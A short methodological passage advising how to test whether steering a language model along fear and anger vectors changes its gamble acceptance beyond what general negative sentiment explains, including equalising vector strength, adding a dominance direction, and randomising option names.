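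Suppose steering the model along a negative-sentiment vector reduces the share of gambles it accepts by 10 percentage points, and the fear and anger vectors have cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 with that vector. If only sentiment matters, steering equally far along the fear and anger vectors should reduce the share by 8 and 7 points. If fear instead reduces it by 15 points and anger increases it by 5, sentiment doesn't explain the remaining differences of −7 and +12 points.

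The directions should be equally strong, but giving them equal length doesn't ensure this. In the smaller model that Khan and colleagues studied, removing neutral variation from a valence direction while keeping its length the same more than tripled its effect on tweets. The researcher should therefore also run a version with strengths set so that all the directions make ordinary text equally negative.

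Fear and anger also differ in dominance, the third scale in Mohammad's lexicon, because angry people usually feel more in control than frightened ones. Adding a dominance direction would show whether this broad scale, rather than a specific emotion, explains the result. Finally, a fear vector probably makes words such as "danger" and "safe" more likely, which could decide the answer directly, so the options should have arbitrary names in random order, like the zones in Berg and Kaiser's experiment.
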